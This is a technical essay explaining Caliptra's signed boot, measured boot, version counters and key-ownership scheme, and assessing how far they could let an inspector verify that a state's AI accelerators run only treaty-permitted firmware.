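# Caliptra and signed-and-measured boot as a basis for AI treaty verification

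## Roots of trust, Caliptra's origin, and the question for AI treaties

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip makers can build into datacenter processors, including the accelerators (such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. It occupies a small part of the processor, which is a system on a chip (SoC). When the chip starts, Caliptra runs its own firmware only if that firmware carries a valid signature (signed boot). It also records what the chip loaded (measured boot) and reports that record, signed with a key unique to the chip (attestation).

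AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra for cloud computing, where customers rent machines they will never see and want evidence of what those machines are running. A treaty on AI would raise much the same problem between governments. One state would promise to limit how it uses its accelerators, and another state, with no reason to take its word, would want evidence that it was complying.

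### Some vocabulary

A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public algorithm computes from a file of any length. Download pages for large programs sometimes list one so that users can run the same algorithm on the file they received and compare the two strings. Changing a single letter of the file produces a very different hash, and with a modern algorithm nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Nobody can learn anything about a file from its hash alone, so a hash is useful only to someone who has the file or trusts someone who does. In this field, a measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.

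A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a certain secret. The signer has two matching keys, a private one she keeps to herself and a public one anyone may have. She signs the file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Phones check every app update this way. The phone already holds the developer's public key, so an update from an impostor fails the check. A valid signature shows which key signed the file, but not that the app is harmless or that the key's owner signed it, since a thief who has copied the private key can sign just as well.

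Firmware is the low-level software that a device loads at startup to control its hardware. In a washing machine, it turns a button press into movements of valves and a motor. On an AI accelerator, it controls functions such as power, memory protection and the links to neighbouring chips.

Manufacturers can update most firmware to fix faults. ROM, or read-only memory, holds code built into the chip's circuitry, so faults in it are permanent. Fuses fall between the two, because each is a bit that can be written once and never reset. Chip makers use them for values that differ from chip to chip or are set after the ROM is made, such as hashes of public keys, secrets, and counters that must never decrease.

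RTL, short for register-transfer level, is the source code that describes a chip's logic. Software tools turn it into a physical layout, and a factory turns the layout into silicon. A buyer who has reviewed the RTL would still have to inspect the chip itself to learn whether it matches the code.

The root of trust is the part of a chip that every later security check relies on and that nothing else on the chip checks. Weights and measures rely on a similar chain. A market inspector tests a shop's scale with a reference weight, and a laboratory tests the reference weight against a better one. Until 2019 the chain ended at a metal cylinder in a vault outside Paris. The kilogram was defined as that cylinder's mass, so no test could show that the cylinder was wrong.

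### Why nothing checks the first code

A chip starts in stages, with a small program loading a larger one, which may load another larger still, until the processor is ready for work. Each stage can check the next by computing its hash and verifying its signature, and runs it only if the check succeeds. Nothing checks the first stage. Adding an earlier program to check it would make that program the unchecked first stage. Using a second chip on the circuit board has the same problem, because that chip also has a first stage.

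Checking afterwards does not help much either, because a doctored first stage could load a forbidden program and record the hash of a permitted one. Every later check or report that relied on that record would indicate that the permitted program had been loaded.

Designers therefore have to justify trust in the first code without relying on a check at start-up. They put it in ROM, so nobody can alter it once the chip is made, and keep it short enough to read in full. Caliptra's designers also publish it. Readers may still have missed a problem, and the factory may have put different code in the chip, but people can take their time investigating both possibilities.

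The location of the root of trust also matters. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, which announced Caliptra, said that processors offered uneven protection and that the industry made up for it with a separate root of trust on the motherboard. The wires to a separate chip are exposed, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification (revision 2.1) warns that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can get past such a chip with an interposer, a small device that sits on the wires and alters what passes along them. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to reach, but the rest of the processor still comes from a company that may have published nothing about it.

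The specification requires this inner root of trust to verify and measure its own code and configuration, sign the measurements with a key unique to the chip, and report them to an outside party who can judge them. Configuration must be measured because some settings undo the other protections. For example, an operator who can switch on a debugging mode may be able to read a customer's unencrypted data from the chip, even though all the firmware is genuine.

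### Where Caliptra came from

Facebook started the Open Compute Project in 2011 to bring open-source habits to datacenter hardware. The group announced Caliptra at its San Jose summit on 18 October 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware*, 2022). Caliptra's four founding companies jointly wrote the first specification, version 0.5. In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, Microsoft promised to accompany it with open RTL that other chip makers could build into their current designs, and firmware written entirely in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

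Cloud companies buy processors, storage drives and network cards from many suppliers, and Caliptra's founders complained that each supplier had its own root of trust, often a proprietary one. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, told reporters that the industry had been heading for "a number of bifurcated solutions", according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust*. Confidential computing added pressure because it requires each chip to prove its own condition. It isolates and encrypts a customer's data even while a processor works on it, so that the cloud operator cannot read it.

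Caliptra's designers kept the design narrow because they expected companies to agree sooner on a small specification, reuse it in more products and find it easier to publish. They intend chip makers to use the reference code unmodified. The specification does not cover how a chip maker fits the block into a particular factory's process, physical countermeasures in the layout, testing after manufacture, or certification. Most of these concern turning the design into a physical chip.

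On 13 December 2022 the Caliptra project moved its code to the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source chip designs. The alliance maintains the RTL, test suite and firmware, while the specification stays with the Open Compute Project (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The small processor inside Caliptra, VeeR, is also an open design, which the alliance already hosted. Its RTL and test bench are under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may read or reuse them.

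The 1.x releases gave chips an identity and a way to store and report measurements. Caliptra is passive in these versions, so other parts of the chip start the processor and send Caliptra the measurements. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 1.1 added faster hardware for checking signatures. Version 1.2 added commands that let a chip load a signed list of approved firmware, called a manifest, and check other firmware against it.

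Version 2.0 introduced a second mode, the Caliptra Subsystem, in which the block has its own control processor and takes on firmware updates and recovery from corrupted firmware. It also added support for firmware signatures made with ML-DSA, an algorithm that cryptographers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers. That would matter to a treaty meant to last for decades, since a state with one could forge the older kind of signature.

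Version 2.1 followed in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) presented it as a refinement of 2.0, with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys, and a key-management scheme for self-encrypting storage drives that has little bearing on AI accelerators. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft that month, put the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them in cryptographic hardware and key storage. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is under seven million transistors, excluding memories, compared with tens of billions in a current AI accelerator.

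Caliptra 2.1 is the latest version with a confirmed release, and version 2.2 is on the way. The project's release list ended at 2.1 in May 2026. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) described talks on 2.2 in its guide to the Open Compute Project summit of 12–15 October, but gave no release date. Version 2.2 will let a chip receive its firmware over USB at start-up and comes with broader testing of the design.

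The Caliptra project numbers the RTL, the ROM and the updatable firmware separately, because only the firmware can be changed after a chip is made. According to the release list, a chip with 1.0 logic and a 1.0 ROM can run 1.2 firmware, but it will never have the functions that need 1.1 logic or a 1.2 ROM. A datacenter that has bought accelerators over several years could therefore have several versions of Caliptra, and an inspector would need to know which chip had which.

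### A host, an inspector and a list of firmware

Suppose a state, the host, runs a cluster of accelerators in its own datacenter, and every accelerator contains Caliptra. An agreement limits the accelerators to firmware on an agreed list. An inspector, who may work for a rival state or an international body, must confirm that the host is keeping to the list, without seeing the host's AI models or data.

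Such an agreement could plausibly regulate firmware because every program on the accelerator runs on top of it. The listed firmware might, for instance, limit the speed of the links between chips. A cluster with slow links can still serve finished models to users, but training a very large new model becomes very slow because it needs constant traffic between thousands of chips. The firmware might instead count the computation each chip performs.

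In outline, the inspector requests a report from a chip, and the chip returns hashes of the firmware it loaded, signed with its own key. The inspector checks the signature and compares each hash with the reference value for the permitted firmware. The scheme's main attraction for the host is that firmware hashes reveal nothing about a model's weights or training data.

Cloud companies and their customers want something similar, but their situation is easier. A cloud operator normally wants the check to work because customers pay for it, and the operator, customer and chip maker can usually sue one another. Under a treaty, the suspected party owns the chips. This host keeps them in its own buildings for years and may have authority over the company that designed them or the factory that made them. The inspector's side may also be tempted to gain hidden access to the host's chips or look at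 its models.

The Caliptra specification allows for an attacker with unrestricted access to the chip's pins, connectors and ports, who may vary the voltage, measure radio emissions or pour liquid nitrogen over the package. It excludes attacks that require opening the chip, although a determined state has laboratories that can do this.

One gap would be enough for a host that wanted to cheat. It could leave the firmware and the signatures alone and do the forbidden work in software that no hash in the report covers. Or the report could be complete and genuine, and come from a chip whose maker had wired in a way around the check. Two states that distrust each other could both rely on Caliptra only if all of the following held:

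1. No party acting alone can change, unseen, which firmware runs.
2. Nobody can forge a report.
3. The report covers what the agreement is about.
4. Both sides can tie a reported hash to source code that they have read.
5. The manufactured chip matches the published design.
6. Both sides would accept the chip and install it.

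## Signed boot and measured boot, and how Caliptra does both

Engineers use several names, inconsistently, for a boot process that includes some kind of check. For that reason, *Hardware Secure Boot*, from the Open Compute Project's security working group, avoids "verified boot" and "trusted boot" and defines only two terms.

Secure boot, the industry's name for signed boot, is "the mechanism that verifies the integrity of every code being loaded" before the chip runs it. The group's main example is checking the code for a signature from an approved signer. If a check fails, the chip can, for instance, try a backup copy of its firmware, as long as it checks that copy too.

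Measured boot collects "measurements (hashes) of every code being loaded" and reports them through attestation. It does not stop any code from running. Whoever requested the report decides whether the code was acceptable, normally after it has run.

An office might have a door that opens only with a valid pass and a camera that records everyone who enters. The door keeps out people without a pass, but it doesn't record which pass holders came in. The owner can find that out only by watching the footage, and the camera can't keep anyone out.

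The working group requires signed boot to begin the check in code that nobody can change, and requires that code to compare the signer's public key with a value in the hardware that firmware cannot alter. The chip may not use a private key for the check, so an attacker who extracts everything the chip uses for checking still cannot sign firmware. The chip must also copy the firmware into its internal memory before checking it. If it checked the firmware on an external memory chip and loaded it afterwards, an attacker could present the genuine firmware for the check and swap it before the load.

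### How a chip keeps a record that nobody can trim

A chip with measured boot keeps its record in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means replacing the old value as follows:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means that one string directly follows the other, and SHA-384 is a hash algorithm whose output is always 384 bits long. The register therefore stays the same size however many measurements the chip adds. Suppose a chip loads three pieces of firmware with hashes m1, m2 and m3, and the register starts at zero:

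P1 = SHA-384(0 ‖ m1)

P2 = SHA-384(P1 ‖ m2)

P3 = SHA-384(P2 ‖ m3)

The chip reports only P3, and nobody can work out the three hashes from it, so the host also supplies a log listing m1, m2 and m3. The inspector replays the log by repeating the three calculations, then compares her result with the P3 that the chip signed. If the host has deleted m2 from the log, she calculates SHA-384(P1 ‖ m3), which doesn't match P3.

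As a toy example, suppose the "hash" multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. Measurements of 12, 45 and 30 take the register from 0 to 12, then 29, then 33. If the host hides the 45 by submitting a log of 12 and 30, the inspector computes 14, which doesn't match the register. Reordering the log to 45, 12, 30 also fails, since it gives 19. The toy hash is easy to cheat, because a false log of 12 and 49 also gives 33. To cheat SHA-384 this way, the host would have to find a different input with the same hash, which is not practical.

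Replaying the log reveals tampering, so the host can keep the log in ordinary storage without the chip protecting it. If the host loses the log, the inspector cannot interpret the number she has and would have to treat the chip as having failed.

A successful replay proves that the log contains everything the chip recorded, but replay can't detect code that the chip never measured. Each start-up stage therefore has to measure the next before starting it.

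### Five ways to run the wrong firmware

Suppose an agreement lists the permitted firmware, every listed version slows the links between accelerators, and the host wants to run unlisted firmware. The table compares what happens on four kinds of chip. In the first four rows, the inspector requests a report while the firmware in question is running.

| What the host runs | Neither | Signed boot only | Measured boot only | Both |
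|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware without a valid signature | Runs, unseen | Chip rejects it | Runs, with an unknown hash in the report | Chip rejects it |
| Firmware signed with a stolen key | Runs, unseen | Runs, unseen | Runs, with an unknown hash in the report | Runs, with an unknown hash in the report |
| Firmware from the real signer that is not on the list | Runs, unseen | Runs, unseen | Runs, with an unlisted hash in the report | Runs, with an unlisted hash in the report |
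| An old signed version with a known flaw | Runs, unseen | Runs, unseen, unless a version counter blocks it | Runs, with the old hash in the report | Chip rejects it if the counter is up to date; otherwise the old hash is in the report |
| Other firmware between two inspections, followed by a power cycle | Could have been anything | Must have had a valid signature | Could have been anything | Must have had a valid signature |

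Signed boot stops the host's engineers from running firmware they wrote themselves, because they do not have the signing key. If they steal the key, signed boot accepts their firmware, but measured boot still reports its hash, and the inspector can see that the hash does not match the approved firmware. The signer, which might never have learned of the theft otherwise, can then revoke the key.

A more ordinary problem is firmware that the vendor did sign but that is not on the treaty's list. Vendors sign test builds, special versions for large customers and regular updates. The vendor's normal commercial firmware, which runs the links at full speed, carries the same kind of signature as the slowed version on the list. The host may well already have a copy and can load it without help.

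Old versions remain a threat because signatures do not expire. A file that the vendor signed in 2024 will still pass the check in 2030, even if researchers have since found a serious flaw in it. An attacker can load the old version and then use the flaw to take control. The attacker's own code never goes through the loading process, so the report contains only the old version's hash. The inspector should take every flawed version off the list and treat its hash like an unknown one.

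An agreement most needs both mechanisms when the cluster is power-cycled. Suppose the inspector collects reports on 1 March and 1 June. In mid-March the host shuts the cluster down, starts it with firmware that allows full-speed links, trains a large model for ten weeks, then shuts it down again and restores the listed firmware. Because PCRs lose their contents when the power goes off, the 1 June reports contain no record of what ran in April, even though they are genuine and every hash in them is on the list.

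If the chips only have measured boot, the April firmware could have been anything the host's engineers were able to write. Adding signed boot limits it to firmware that the approved signers had signed. The inspector can then ask the signers for every version they have signed that the chip would still accept, which is a finite collection that both states could examine.

Signed boot alone would limit April's firmware in the same way, but the inspector would not know what the chips were running on 1 June. She would also have to trust the host's account of whether the signature check was on and which keys it accepted. A chip that also has measured boot can measure and report those settings.

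This limit depends on which firmware has been signed. An accelerator built before the agreement may accept years of commercial versions with full-speed links, and the host could have used any of them in April. Besides adding a slowed version to a list, someone has to make the chips reject the older versions, by revoking the keys that signed them or raising a version counter.

More frequent requests would also help. If every chip had to answer once an hour, a secret run would have to fit into the hour between two answers, which is far too short for training that takes weeks.

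### Caliptra's check of its own firmware

Caliptra applies signed boot to its own firmware, but its role in checking and measuring the rest of the chip depends on how the chip maker integrates it. Its firmware contains two programs, a small loader called the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The FMC is the earliest code on the chip that can change after manufacture. It starts the runtime firmware, which stays in memory and answers requests, including requests for reports.

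The two programs arrive in a package with a manifest. The manifest's preamble contains public keys and signatures, its table of contents contains the hash of each program, and its header contains the hash of the table. Signers sign only the header. Changing one byte of the runtime firmware would change its hash, which would no longer match the one in the table. Changing the table to fit would change its hash, which would no longer match the one in the signed header. This arrangement saves time at start-up because verifying a signature takes more work than computing a hash.

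CHIPS Alliance breaks the check into twelve steps in its 2.1 specification. Some of them only prepare for others, and they come down to the following:

1. The ROM hashes the package's list of approved vendor keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It hashes the vendor keys that signed this package and looks for those hashes in the approved list.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash in the fuses, if the chip has one there.
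4. It reads the revocation fuses to see whether anyone has retired the vendor keys in use.
5. It hashes the header and verifies the vendor's signatures.
6. It verifies the owner's signatures, which also cover a field that the owner fills in.
7. It hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the hash in the header.
8. It hashes the FMC and the runtime firmware and compares the results with the table.
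9. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

If any of these steps fails at power-on, Caliptra treats the failure as a fatal error. It does not run the firmware, erases the keys it holds in memory, and signals the failure to the rest of the chip.

The package includes its own public keys. An attacker can put his own keys in a package and sign it with them, but the hash of his key list will not match the one in the fuses, so the ROM will stop at step 1. Storing only a hash also saves fuses, which take up space on the chip. A single 384-bit hash covers four vendor keys of one type and up to 32 of another, and revoking a key takes one more bit.

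The vendor and the owner each sign with two algorithms. One is ECDSA on the P-384 curve, an older algorithm whose signatures a quantum computer could forge. The other is quantum-resistant, either LMS, which builds signatures entirely out of hashes, or ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. A fuse setting determines which of these two the ROM checks. Both signatures must be valid, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. Requiring both also protects against the discovery of a weakness in ML-DSA, which researchers have had far less time to attack than ECDSA.

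An LMS key can sign only a limited number of files. Caliptra's version allows 32,768 (2^15) signatures per key, and a vendor can have 32 keys, for about a million signatures in total. Each signature includes the number of the one-time key that produced it, and the signer must never use a one-time key twice.

Those numbers could help an inspector who wants to see everything the vendor has signed. If two published versions had the numbers 40 and 45, she could ask what happened to the four in between. But the vendor could have skipped them innocently, and it could use a high number for a secret file, so the numbers would only supplement other evidence. ML-DSA has no such numbering.

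A chip that the factory has not yet provisioned still has blank fuses. It continues booting even if the hash in step 1 does not match, and it skips step 9. The ROM records the chip's provisioning state, so the inspector could reject a report from such a chip.

CHIPS Alliance also publishes a "fake ROM" for simulating the design before manufacture, which skips the firmware check by default to save time. If a factory installed the fake ROM in a real chip, nothing on the chip would detect it. But the fake ROM uses the same ready-made certificates every time, so an inspector who expected each chip to have unique certificates should notice.

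### The version counter

Caliptra uses the security version number in step 9 to protect against old firmware with known flaws, which is called anti-rollback protection. The vendor includes this number in each signed package, and the chip's fuses hold a counter that can only go up. If the firmware's number is lower than the counter, the ROM rejects the firmware even though its signatures are valid.

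For example, a chip whose counter is at 5 will run firmware numbered 5 or higher. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 5, and the vendor releases a corrected version numbered 6. After loading version 6, the host can still go back to version 5 until someone burns another fuse to move the counter to 6. An inspector should therefore check the counter in the report as well as the number of the running firmware.

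An agreement could use the same counter to retire firmware that was never flawed, such as the commercial versions with full-speed links. The vendor would give the treaty version a higher number than every earlier version, and the parties would then have the counter raised on every chip. Each counter must allow at least 64 steps, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use the steps sparingly, so there is room for a treaty version but not for a new step with every minor update.

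Firmware other than Caliptra's own would limit the links, though. The 2.1 design has a separate counter for the signed manifest that lists firmware for the rest of the chip, and the parties would need to raise that counter too.

Chip makers can also switch anti-rollback off by burning a single fuse. The option exists because some operators prefer to manage old versions with a separate security chip on the circuit board. This fuse can be burned at the factory or later in the field. CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who may burn fuses in the field, but leaves the method to them.

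A host that found a way to burn this fuse could load any old firmware version whose signing key was still valid. It could not hide the burn, because the ROM records the fuse's state every time it loads firmware and nobody can restore the fuse.

### PCR0 to PCR3 and updates without a restart

Caliptra has 32 PCRs, four of which record measurements of its own firmware. These form two pairs, each with one register for the current firmware and one that accumulates the history of measurements.

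| Register | What it covers | What extends it | During an update without a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | FMC and security settings, current | ROM | Starts again from empty |
| PCR1 | FMC and security settings, cumulative | ROM | Keeps its value and grows |
| PCR2 | Runtime firmware and manifest, current | FMC | Starts again from empty |
| PCR3 | Runtime firmware and manifest, cumulative | FMC | Keeps its value and grows |

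The ROM extends PCR0 and PCR1 four times each when it loads firmware. It begins with a short list of settings, which includes:

- whether the chip is in its production state and whether debug access is locked
- whether anyone has switched off anti-rollback
- which of the vendor's keys signed the firmware
- the firmware's security version number and the value of the counter
- whether the owner's key hash is in the fuses

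It then adds the hashes of the vendor's keys, the owner's keys and the FMC. Measuring the keys distinguishes packages that contain identical programs signed by different parties. The Open Compute Project's working group recommends measuring the signing keys in every signed-boot design.

The pairs exist because datacenter operators dislike restarting machines. Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working, which is called a hitless update. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the update restarts only Caliptra's small processor and leaves Caliptra's registers and memories as they were, so the cumulative record survives.

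The ROM repeats the whole signature check on the new package. It also checks that the vendor keys, the owner keys and the FMC have not changed since the last cold boot (a start from power-off), so an update can change only the runtime firmware. If either check fails, Caliptra keeps running the old version.

CHIPS Alliance uses an example with three firmware versions to explain why a history is needed. Version A is good, version B has a dangerous flaw, and version C is good. One chip starts with A and updates to B and then to C without a restart, while another chip of the same type updates directly from A to C. A record of only the first and current versions would be identical for the two chips. The first chip may still be compromised, because an attacker could have used the flaw in B to change something in memory that C then inherited.

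Let a, b and c stand for the measurements of the three versions. (The FMC actually records two hashes for each version, one for the runtime firmware and one for the manifest, but the logic is the same.) PCR2 on both chips is SHA-384(0 ‖ c). PCR3 differs:

A to B to C: SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c)

A to C: SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ a) ‖ c)

An inspector who wants to confirm that a chip has not run B since it was last powered on starts by sending it a random number. The chip has to sign that number in its answer, so the host cannot pass off an old report as new. She then works upwards through the chip's software, in the same order in which it started:

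1. She checks certificates which show that the answer comes from a genuine Caliptra chip.
2. She checks the hash of the FMC, which the ROM recorded before the FMC ran.
3. She checks the hash of the runtime firmware, which the FMC recorded before the runtime firmware ran. If it is B, she stops and rejects the chip.
4. She replays the log and compares the result with PCR3.
5. She reads through the log and looks for b.

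The order matters because the runtime firmware reads PCR3 and puts its value in the report. If B were running, it could report a false value. But B cannot hide that it is running, because the FMC measured it first. Once she knows that the current firmware is A or C, she can trust the value of PCR3 and therefore the log.

If she finds b in the log, she also has reason to doubt some measurements of other parts of the chip. Those parts send their measurements to Caliptra, which keeps some of them in ordinary memory, where b could have altered them, although b could not have removed its own measurement from PCR3. The sensible response would be to have the host cold-restart the chip and ask for a new report.

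The same record would reveal that a host had updated to forbidden firmware and then switched back. If F is the forbidden version, a chip that went from A to F and back to A has the same PCR2 as a chip that never left A, but its PCR3 includes f, the measurement of F. The host can remove f only by cutting the power.

Caliptra also restricts access to keys after a temporary return to old firmware. The ROM tracks the lowest security version number of any firmware that has run since the last cold boot, and firmware can obtain certain keys only for that number and lower ones. A chip that moves from number 7 to 6 and back to 7 cannot use the keys for 7, or decrypt data encrypted under them, until its next cold boot. This protects secrets from a flawed old version, but an inspector can learn little from it, because the cold boot that restores the keys also removes the evidence of the rollback.

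### What a cold boot erases

Caliptra keeps its firmware and its record during a warm reset, in which the power stays on. After a cold boot, all 32 PCRs are empty, and Caliptra has lost the lowest security version number and the measurements from other parts of the chip. The host may still have the old log on disk, but the chip no longer has a register value that the inspector could compare it with.

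Reports that the inspector collected before a shutdown remain valid evidence, so an agreement could require a final report before every planned shutdown. A host that wanted to avoid these reports might pass off planned shutdowns as power cuts, so an unusual number of power cuts could be a sign of evasion.

Losing the record is mostly harmless for a cloud company. If a chip has gone from A to B to C and then starts from cold with C, its record lists only C. The cold start also erases whatever an attacker did to the chip's memory through the flaw in B, so the clean record is a fair description of the chip's condition. But a treaty inspector wants to know what the chip was doing in April, and she can't learn that from its condition in June.

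The fuses do survive, so she can draw some conclusions about the time between two inspections. The factory burned in the hash of the vendor's key list, so it was the same in April as in June. If the counter was at 6 on 1 March, it was at least 6 throughout the spring. If the report of 1 June shows that the anti-rollback fuse was intact, it was intact all along. She can therefore conclude that every version of Caliptra's firmware that ran normally in the spring had the vendor's signature and a number of 6 or higher.

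She can learn less about revoked keys. The ROM records which vendor keys signed the current firmware, but it does not add the revocation fuses to PCR0. The counter is the better tool for an agreement that needs to retire old firmware and prove remotely that it has been retired.

The owner's signature may also be weak evidence of what ran between inspections. If the owner's key hash is not in the fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the package at each cold boot and keeps it only until the power goes off, so a different owner key could have signed April's firmware. The ROM records whether the hash is in the fuses, so the inspector can at least check this for each chip.

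Debug access weakens these conclusions. Engineers sometimes need to control Caliptra's processor directly to investigate a fault, and anyone with that control can operate it without signed firmware. Caliptra replaces its secrets with dummy values in debug mode, so the chip cannot produce a genuine report during the session. But the only way back to normal operation is a cold boot, which clears the record, so later reports would not show that the chip had been debugged.

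In Caliptra's subsystem mode, anyone unlocking a finished chip for debugging must sign a random challenge from the chip with keys whose hash is stored in it. In the older passive mode, the surrounding chip controls debug access. The inspector therefore has to know who can authorise debugging as well as who can sign firmware.

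## Who can sign Caliptra's firmware

Between inspections, signed boot is the only thing that limits which firmware the host can run, and that limit is only as reliable as the people who control the signing keys. Caliptra's ROM requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner. According to CHIPS Alliance, the vendor vouches that the firmware is genuine, and the owner ensures that its machines accept only updates it has authorised. Under the Open Compute Project's rules for signed boot, a chip that checks two signatures must enforce both equally, so neither signer can override the other.

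### What each key can do

The factory burns the hash of the vendor's key list into the chip, which then runs only Caliptra firmware that the vendor has signed. The vendor cannot load firmware onto machines it does not control, and it cannot keep the firmware's hash out of the chip's report. But the key list doesn't show who has copies of the private keys. A vendor may have given its government a copy before selling the first chip, and the chips' reports would not reveal this.

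The owner can refuse an update that the vendor has signed, but it cannot run firmware it wrote itself, because the vendor's signature would be missing. This veto works only if the chip holds a hash of the owner's keys, which the owner can choose to have burned into the fuses after buying the chip.

Without that hash, the ROM accepts any owner key included in the firmware package. Anyone can generate a key pair, put the public key in the package and sign with the private key, so checking the owner's signature doesn't restrict who can sign as the owner. Caliptra reports a hash of the owner key in use, but the inspector needs the host's help to interpret it. The certificate contains a single hash computed over both parties' keys and several security settings, and she needs the individual values to recompute it.

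Caliptra enforces the owner's key only if it receives a hash of that key, which start-up code outside Caliptra copies from the fuses into one of Caliptra's registers. A fault in that code could disable the owner's veto, so an agreement that relies on the owner's signature should reject any chip whose report shows no hash of the owner's key.

In subsystem mode, the same two parties' keys also authenticate the manifest of firmware for other parts of the chip. In passive mode, the chip maker has to protect that firmware with its own scheme.

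The fuses relevant to signing are:

| What the fuses hold | Size | When it can be set |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the vendor's key list | 384 bits | At the factory |
| Hash of the owner's key list | 384 bits | In the field |
| Revoked vendor ECDSA keys | 4 bits, one per key | In the field |
| Revoked vendor LMS keys | 32 bits, one per key | In the field |
| Revoked vendor ML-DSA keys | 4 bits, one per key | In the field |
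| Version counter for Caliptra's firmware | 128 bits | In the field |
| Switch that turns the counter off | 1 bit | At the factory or in the field |

Every package needs two valid vendor signatures, so the chip rejects a package if either of its signing keys has been revoked. The Open Compute Project does not allow anyone to revoke the last valid key of either type, so a vendor that uses ML-DSA can revoke three ECDSA keys and three ML-DSA keys. If the vendor revokes them one at a time and signs new firmware with the remaining keys, it can invalidate all its earlier firmware six times. With LMS instead of ML-DSA, it can do so 34 times. A treaty could use one of these revocations to retire commercial firmware, in addition to raising the version counter.

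The owner's hash covers a list of keys, so the owner can switch to another key on the list. The chip will still accept the old key, though, because the owner's keys have no revocation fuses. A thief with the old key would also need the vendor's signature to get firmware accepted.

CHIPS Alliance notes that its fuse table needs updating for the 2.x subsystem, and newer documents already differ from it. CHIPS Alliance's *rom fuses* describes a 16-bit fuse field in the subsystem that selects among several slots for vendor key hashes. If a vendor fills more than one slot, the vendor keys in force could change after the chip leaves the factory, and the inspector could no longer assume that the vendor keys in the June report were also in force in April. She would need to know what every slot contains and who can burn the selection bits.

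### Changing owners

Once someone burns an owner's hash into the fuses, the chip belongs to that owner for good, which is a problem for anyone who wants to resell it. Hillier and Zhang, who work at NVIDIA, wrote the Open Compute Project's specification for device ownership transfer to solve this. The owner gets two keys. The signing key approves firmware, and the locking key controls who may replace the signing key. A chip can be in one of four states:

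- **Uninitialized:** the chip has no owner, and only the vendor's signature counts.
- **Volatile:** the chip has a signing key but forgets it when the power goes off, so another device on the board has to supply it again.
- **Locked:** the chip keeps both keys through a power cycle, and changing the signing key requires the locking key.
- **Disabled:** the chip has only a locking key. Only the vendor signs firmware, and nobody else can become the owner without the locking key.

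Whoever first installs a key on an ownerless chip becomes its owner. Earlier proposals required the vendor or the previous owner to authorise each transfer. Hillier and Zhang considered this too much work for companies with very large numbers of machines. They acknowledged that a thief could install a key first, and relied on attestation and recovery procedures to deal with this.

Caliptra's version stores the owner's keys in a small record in ordinary flash memory instead of burning them into fuses. The record includes a code that only that chip can compute. The code depends on a secret in the chip and on a row of fuses that counts changes of ownership. Locking or unlocking the chip burns one of these fuses, so old records stop working.

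For example, suppose a company locks a new chip, which moves the count from 0 to 1. Unlocking the chip to sell it raises the count to 2, and the buyer raises it to 3 by locking the chip again. If the seller puts its old record back in the flash memory, the chip rejects the record because it was made for a count of 1. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 of these fuses, enough for 32 cycles of locking and unlocking, and the reference design has 256.

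This count survives a power cycle, so an inspector could compare readings over time. If it was 3 in March and 5 in June, someone changed the chip's ownership or keys in between. Hillier and Zhang recommend including the ownership state and the hashes of both keys in the chip's report, but their list does not mention the count, so an agreement would have to require it. The count would not reveal the installation of a volatile key, because that does not burn a fuse.

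A vendor can remove a chip's owner by signing a random challenge from the chip. This override exists because owners sometimes lose their keys and vendors need to repair returned chips. In CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, it burns a fuse and writes an empty ownership record. The override is hard to reconcile with the Open Compute Project's signed-boot rules, which forbid manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys or recovery keys. Hillier and Zhang suggest that vendors could let owners disable it when they install a locking key, but leave the choice to the vendor. An owner who disables it and then loses the locking key may be left with a chip that nobody can repair.

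The minimum firmware version is treated as the owner's choice, and it returns to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes. A treaty that needs a permanent minimum should therefore use the fuse counter.

CHIPS Alliance's undated article *Device Ownership Transfer* describes the Caliptra project as still "implementing" the feature in the subsystem, so an inspector could not assume that a given 2.x chip has it.

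### Vendor and owner both in the host's country

These rules were made for companies, so how well they would hold up against governments can only be inferred. To hold up, they must prevent any party acting alone from secretly changing which firmware runs.

If the vendor and the owner are both in the host's country, the host's government can order both to sign, so the owner's signature adds no protection beyond the vendor's. The government could have the vendor produce firmware that allows full-speed links, give it a version number the chips will accept, and keep it off any list supplied to the inspector.

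Measured boot would expose the secret firmware only if it were running when the inspector requested a report, so the host would run it between reports and cold-boot the chips before the next one. The arrangement fails the test for any period in which she collects no reports. The host would also control the vendor's certificate authority, which certifies each chip's identity.

If two rival states each designed their own accelerators, each would have to accept chips whose firmware the other government could have signed at will.

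### Vendor in the inspector's country

The vendor's signature is a check on a host that imports its accelerators from the inspector's country, because the host cannot order the vendor to sign anything. To get new firmware signed, the host would have to steal the vendor's private keys or persuade someone at the vendor to help. It can still use any old version that the vendor signed and the chips accept, but the inspector's government can require the vendor to hand over a complete list of those versions.

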